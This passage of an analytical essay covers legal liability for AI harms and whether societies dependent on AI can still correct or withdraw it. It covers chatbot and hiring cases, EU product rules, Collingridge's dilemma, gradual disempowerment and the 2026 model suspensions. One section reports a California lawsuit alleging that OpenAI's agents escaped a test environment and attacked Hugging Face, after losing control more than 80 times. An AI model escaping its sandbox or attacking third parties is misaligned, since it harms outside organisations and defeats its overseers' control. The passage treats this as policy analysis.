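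The ruling does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. But the tribunal reached a result similar to principal-agent liability under ordinary negligence law, without giving the chatbot any legal status. That weakens the case for a new regime, at least where a company's software gives customers wrong information.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant is trying to hold a software company liable for decisions that employers formally made. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment system without success, and one rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to its software. In 2025 the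 judge allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the system discriminates. If the agency theory succeeds, a company that makes hiring decisions for employers could be liable alongside them.

### Protecting the person in the driving seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the user. While an authorised self-driving feature is in control, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driving seat with offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding. A regulator can fine the company behind the feature or withdraw its authorisation. The person must still take over when the car properly signals them to, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates injured people and can then claim from the manufacturer.

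This protection would not have covered the drivers in the Uber and Tesla cases, because Uber was testing an unauthorised car and Tesla's Autopilot only assisted a driver who was supposed to stay in charge. The government has said it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Beckers and Teubner would criticise its narrow scope, since they see no good reason to protect people from algorithmic errors on the road but not in hospitals.

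### The EU's product rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless, and expressly covers software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If a defective AI system injures a patient, the developer is liable even if a doctor signed off on the system's output. The developer can't reduce what it owes the patient because the doctor also made a mistake, or use a contract to avoid liability to the patient.

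The patient must still prove that the system was defective (broadly, less safe than people are entitled to expect) and that the defect caused her injury. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes two rules that help her. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. A court must also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. The developer can rebut these presumptions.

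This could greatly help a patient who can't find out which version of the system drafted her diagnosis. But a system that misses one clot in 1,000, far fewer than doctors miss, may not be defective. The Directive also doesn't make the hospital liable for giving its doctors too little time, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these claims. The European Commission proposed in 2022 that courts should, under certain conditions, presume a link between a provider's or user's carelessness and the AI output that caused the harm. It dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer reports that nothing has replaced it. The patient's claim against the hospital therefore still depends mainly on national law.

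### California's case against OpenAI

A current lawsuit concerns harm caused by AI agents acting without a person approving each step. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, from Hugging Face.

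California sued OpenAI on November 16 under its general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

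The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models behave unpredictably and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Both can be true. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face, but a company that tests skilled hacking agents in an insecure environment can expect them to attack someone. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court accepts this reasoning, developers will find it harder to use Matthias's argument that nobody is responsible for a machine's unpredictable actions.

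The state also objects to making the public pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments. This objection is close to Calabresi's principle, since OpenAI could probably secure its test environment more cheaply than everyone else could secure their computers against it. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

### Contracts and insurance

A contract can move liability back to the party that is worse at preventing harm. Suppose a hospital agrees to reimburse the developer of its AI system for any claims by patients. Retraining the system would cost the developer $100,000 and prevent $500,000 of injuries, but the savings would go to the hospital. The developer has no financial reason to retrain it unless the hospital knows enough to demand the work or pay for it. The new EU directive protects the patient's claim against the developer but does not generally forbid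 such agreements between businesses.

These contracts can be useful when both sides understand the risk. A hospital might accept liability for overworking its doctors in return for a lower price. Weaker deployers may have no such choice. The Joint Committee on Human Rights said that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it, and called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

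Insurance is also becoming less dependable. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. Insurers have reason to be cautious, because a fault in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Without cover, a wealthy company might take more care because it would bear its own losses, but a small one could be unable to pay.

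A company can back its promise to keep competent human reviewers by agreeing to pay more than the client's loss if it breaks that promise. English courts enforce such a clause only if it is proportionate to a legitimate interest. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, models a long and severe loss of insurance. In the model, the loss makes these promises worthless, so courts see no interest to protect and stop enforcing the clauses, and they may not resume even after insurance returns. Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised an interest in keeping human reviewers, so this risk remains theoretical.

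### Compensation without an explanation

Even if the patient overcomes these obstacles and receives $100,000 from the developer, she may still not know why the hospital sent her home. The payment alone therefore does not make anyone answerable to her.

Compensation is not the main purpose of liability in Shavell's theory either. He cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive, and notes that ordinary insurance can compensate them much more cheaply. In his view, the main justification for the system's cost has to be that it makes people more careful. Greater care would help future patients but would not give this patient an explanation.

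Strict liability can make an explanation less likely, because the court does not have to ask what anyone did wrong. A negligence trial may treat the doctor unfairly, but it can reveal that she had forty drafts to sign that hour. The EU's disclosure rules preserve some of this benefit, since the patient might learn from the developer's tests that the developer knew its system missed faint clots.

Lawmakers could also separate compensation from investigation. The developer or a fund could pay the patient quickly, while an independent body investigated the cause, as accident investigators do after a plane crash. The investigators would need the hospital's staffing records as well as the developer's logs, because they could not learn from the software alone why the doctor had so little time.

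## Can a society that depends on AI still correct it or withdraw it?

Investigators of the missed clot might conclude that the hospital should stop using its AI system until the developer fixes it. A regulator with the power to order this would first have to consider what would happen to patients in the meantime. The more the hospital depends on the system, the more a shutdown would harm patients, and the less reason anyone has to fear that the regulator will order one. The US government tried to cut off AI models twice in 2026, but neither case fully tested whether a society can withdraw a system it relies on.

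### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Wiener had worried that people would not know when to turn a machine off, but Collingridge's point is that even people who know may find it too expensive to do so.

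*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects of a technology often become clear only once people use it widely and have built it into economic life. Waiting for better evidence therefore does not solve the problem. Suppose a diagnostic system has a fault that harms one patient in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 patients has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. A national roll-out would reveal it, but by then hospitals would have reorganised their work around the system.

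Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. It tends to be high for technologies that take a long time to build, come in large units, need a lot of capital or rely on specialised infrastructure. He advised societies to keep several options open and to prefer those with low control costs. He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners build power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand, consumers get used to plentiful power, and the forecast comes true. A hospital could fall into the same trap if it trains fewer doctors because it expects AI to make the diagnoses, and then needs the AI because it has too few doctors.

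Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, restates the dilemma as a formal argument that a technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is hard. This overlooks a possible middle stage, when some harms are known and the hospital still has enough doctors. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over it. The dilemma is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't prove that late control is impossible.

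### When is a threat to suspend believable?

A sensible regulator will suspend a system only if leaving it running would do more harm than suspending it. Suppose 20 hospitals use the same diagnostic system, and an update makes it miss more clots. The extra mistakes do $2 million of harm a month, and the developer needs three months to fix the system.

| When the fault appears | Harm from continuing | Cost of doing without the system | Worth suspending? |
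|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $6 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Year 5 | $6 million | $12 million | No |
| Year 5, with a tested fallback | $6 million | $4 million | Yes |

If the system is suspended in the first year, the hospitals can pay their doctors overtime to diagnose without it. By the fifth year they have fewer doctors, many of them out of practice, so they would have to cancel appointments. Suspending the system over an equally serious fault would then do more damage than leaving it running until the fault is fixed. The developer can work out that it risks suspension in the first year for any fault that does more than $3 million of harm before it is fixed, but has little reason to fear suspension in the fifth year over one that does $10 million.

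A large loss from withdrawing an AI system is not always a sign of trouble. If the system diagnoses better than doctors ever did, patients will be worse off without it even if every doctor has kept her skills. The argument about dependence concerns the part of the loss that arises because the alternative to the system has got worse. A hospital can separate that part from the rest only if it knows how well its doctors diagnose without the system.

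Withdrawing an AI system is also more disruptive when many organisations share a supplier. When one hospital loses its system, its neighbours can take some of its patients, but they can't if all 20 lose the same system at once. Buying from two vendors doesn't help if both built their products on the same underlying model. *Total Recall*, advice to companies from the consultancy Forrester, therefore recommends asking suppliers which models their products contain and whether they have tested a substitute.

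*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that organisations can make withdrawing AI less disruptive by maintaining independent fallbacks, staff expertise and a tested procedure for switching.

### Institutions that no longer need people

A regulator controls a developer by threatening to withdraw a machine. People also control institutions by threatening to stop cooperating, as when workers strike or soldiers refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could weaken this second kind of threat.

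Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that institutions serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers, and also need the customers those workers become when they spend their wages. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can also steer institutions deliberately, by voting or boycotting, but Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people's work and consent may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far.

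If AI does the work, people can put less pressure on the state by refusing to work. Suppose workers pay 75 per cent of a state's taxes. A strike that halves their earnings would directly reduce the state's revenue by more than a third. If workers pay only 10 per cent and AI companies pay most of the rest, the same strike would directly reduce it by 5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens.

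A society could lose the ability to correct or withdraw AI even if every system does what its owner asks, because competition pushes firms and governments to replace people. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the replacement before the machines are ready.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tried to correct this by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money, citizens would depend on the state for their income, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence the state, as tobacco companies did for decades.

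Rights that people win while they have leverage may outlast that leverage. States already give votes and pensions to people who do not work, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) concedes that laws would protect people who had lost their leverage if the laws still held, but replies that this protection would depend on whoever enforced them. If human police and judges still enforced them, people would have kept some leverage.

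*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose power. An economy may struggle to finance the next generation of data centres if its customers have lost their wages or its government has lost its authority.

The historical evidence does not yet show the predicted decline. By Kulveit and colleagues' own figures, labour's share of US output has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They think AI is different because it could also do the jobs that displaced workers would move to. They propose ways to check this forecast, such as tracking AI's share of output and the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems.

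### Butler's machines

The fear that people might become unable to do without machines is older than computers. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of a remote country have destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years because they feared what machines might become. In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo*, the legal scholar Brownsword asks whether we should do the same. He thinks not, but he thinks the Erewhonians had reason to worry.

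In his view, regulators must protect the conditions for human life, agency, and moral agency before they weigh any other interests. Agency means being able to choose one's own goals and form one's own identity. Moral agency means being able to judge what is right and freely act on it. He thinks regulators should reject as unreasonable any use of AI that would compromise these conditions, whatever its other benefits. He recommends international agencies to monitor the effects of AI, and national commissions to help each society agree on the terms for using it.

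One of his examples is a woman whose digital assistant runs much of her life. He sees little wrong with her using it as a critical friend on moral questions, but a lot wrong with her habitually letting it decide them. Before a society withdraws a system, somebody has to judge whether it does more harm than good. People who had handed over that kind of judgement could keep every legal power to stop a system and have no view of their own about when to use that power.

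It is hard to tell when reliance has gone too far. Brownsword acknowledges that locks and safes make theft harder but have not destroyed morality. He gives regulators a reason to act before the harm is certain, which addresses the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, but he does not give a threshold for acting.

### The nineteen-day withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. A version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, went to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality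 in real time, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The US government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic had restored access by July 1.

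When users lost access to Fable 5, Anthropic's other models stayed available. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports that many users moved to Opus 4.8. The study compares how much code users of Anthropic's coding agent got accepted with and without Fable 5, against a control group. Users did not get more work done with Fable 5, the higher-scoring model, which suggests that losing it did them little harm. The switch may also have changed the speed and usage limits they worked with, so the study measures the effect of the whole change, not just of the model's ability.

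Some developers may have left Anthropic altogether. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study by one commentator, uses traffic data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of the release to 17.7 per cent the next week. The share of GLM models, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from almost nothing to 4.7 per cent, and then to 6.7 per cent. But Z.ai released a cheap new model, GLM-5.2, four days after the US order, and it would have attracted users anyway. Anthropic's own traffic in late June was still higher than before Fable 5 came out. The figures show that developers can switch within days, but they don't measure how many switched because of the order.

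There is little evidence on who was harmed. Anthropic lost some business, and its customers had to change their plans without notice. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), Forrester and Gartner both judged the immediate harm to companies small, because the model had been public for only three days and few had built anything on it. Forrester warned that the next suspension might come later in a model's life. Gartner noted that where no other model is good enough, work may have to "fail back" to humans, which requires people who can still do it.

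In Collingridge's terms, this was an early withdrawal, made when change is easy. It shows that a government can stop a new model within a day when close substitutes exist, but it is little evidence of how easily a government could withdraw a system that hospitals have used for five years.

The case also shows that withdrawal can be too easy. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and that its recent executive order on AI does not say who may halt a deployment. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. The company had an obvious interest in the matter, but its point is fair, because officials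 who do not have to give reasons for an order are hard to hold accountable for it.

The order also cut off people in other countries, who had no vote on it. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, Manthorpe describes "a major panic among non-US thinkers on AI". A British hospital can lose an American model it depends on because of a decision in Washington, while a British regulator who wants the model changed may have much less influence over it.

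### The Pentagon and Claude

The earlier case involved a system already in use. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a version of its model Claude without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label was meant to stop the military and its partners from using Anthropic's products, but the military was reportedly still running Claude in its Maven targeting system on February 28, the day of the Minab strike. President Trump had given the military up to six months to phase Claude out.

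Six months is a long time to keep using a product that the government has called a risk. The military may have had no quick replacement, which would fit the argument about dependence. Or officials may have used the label to pressure the company without ever thinking Claude was dangerous. It is not publicly clear what a faster switch would have cost, or whether the military had tested another model for the same work.

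In this dispute, the government was also trying to remove limits on AI. The power to withdraw a system can therefore make AI less safe if officials use that power to punish a company for its safeguards.

### Lessons from electricity, aviation and banking

Rich societies depend on electricity, aviation and banking, and still regulate all three. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators around the world grounded the model in March 2019, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. Air travel could continue without it because airlines had other aircraft and pilots trained to fly them.

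Banking is a less comforting example. In 2008 governments rescued large banks because letting them fail would have done too much harm, which is the year-five problem on a much bigger scale. The law restored some of the control that this dependence had weakened, but only after the crisis, when regulators made such banks hold more capital and plan for their own orderly closure.

These industries use several tools that might work for AI:

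- **Licensing:** regulators can test a fixed version of an AI system much as they certify an aircraft design. This is harder when the developer updates the system every few months, or when hospitals, banks and schools all use one general-purpose model for different tasks.
- **Accident investigation:** this should carry over well if organisations keep adequate records. Copies of an AI system share the same faults, so the lesson from one failure can protect every user.
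- **Reserves:** money set aside can compensate patients, but it can't replace missing expertise. A hospital can store diesel for its generators for months, whereas doctors keep their skill only by using it.
- **A duty to keep a fallback:** hospitals already test their backup generators. They could also practise working without their AI system for a day, which would show what a suspension would really cost.

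In the example of the 20 hospitals, a tested fallback lowers the cost of suspension from $12 million to $4 million. The regulator can then suspend the system, and society loses $4 million instead of the $6 million it would lose by waiting. If the fallback costs $500,000 a year to maintain and such a fault occurs every two years, society spends $1 million per fault to save $2 million. The case for requiring the fallback by law, as with bank capital, is that much of the harm falls on patients, so the hospitals have less reason to pay for it themselves.

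The comparison fails in one important respect, because everyone notices a power cut, but an AI system that has begun to miss clots looks the same as before. A fallback is of little use if nobody knows when to switch to it, so hospitals would also need regular audits.

### Britain's proposal

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The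 public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

Britain's AI Security Institute briefed Burnham on the risks. It warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The first aim covers both halves of Collingridge's dilemma, since people would have to notice the harm and still be able to act on it. But the proposal is at an early stage, and the announcement concentrates on what developers should do. It includes no duty for hospitals or other users to keep staff who can work without AI, though how hard it is to step in depends largely on having such staff.

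The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may do more to make AI systems easier to withdraw, although its purpose is to protect against attacks. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and IT providers. A hospital that had practised running without its computers in case of an attack would also find it easier to run without an AI system that a regulator had suspended.
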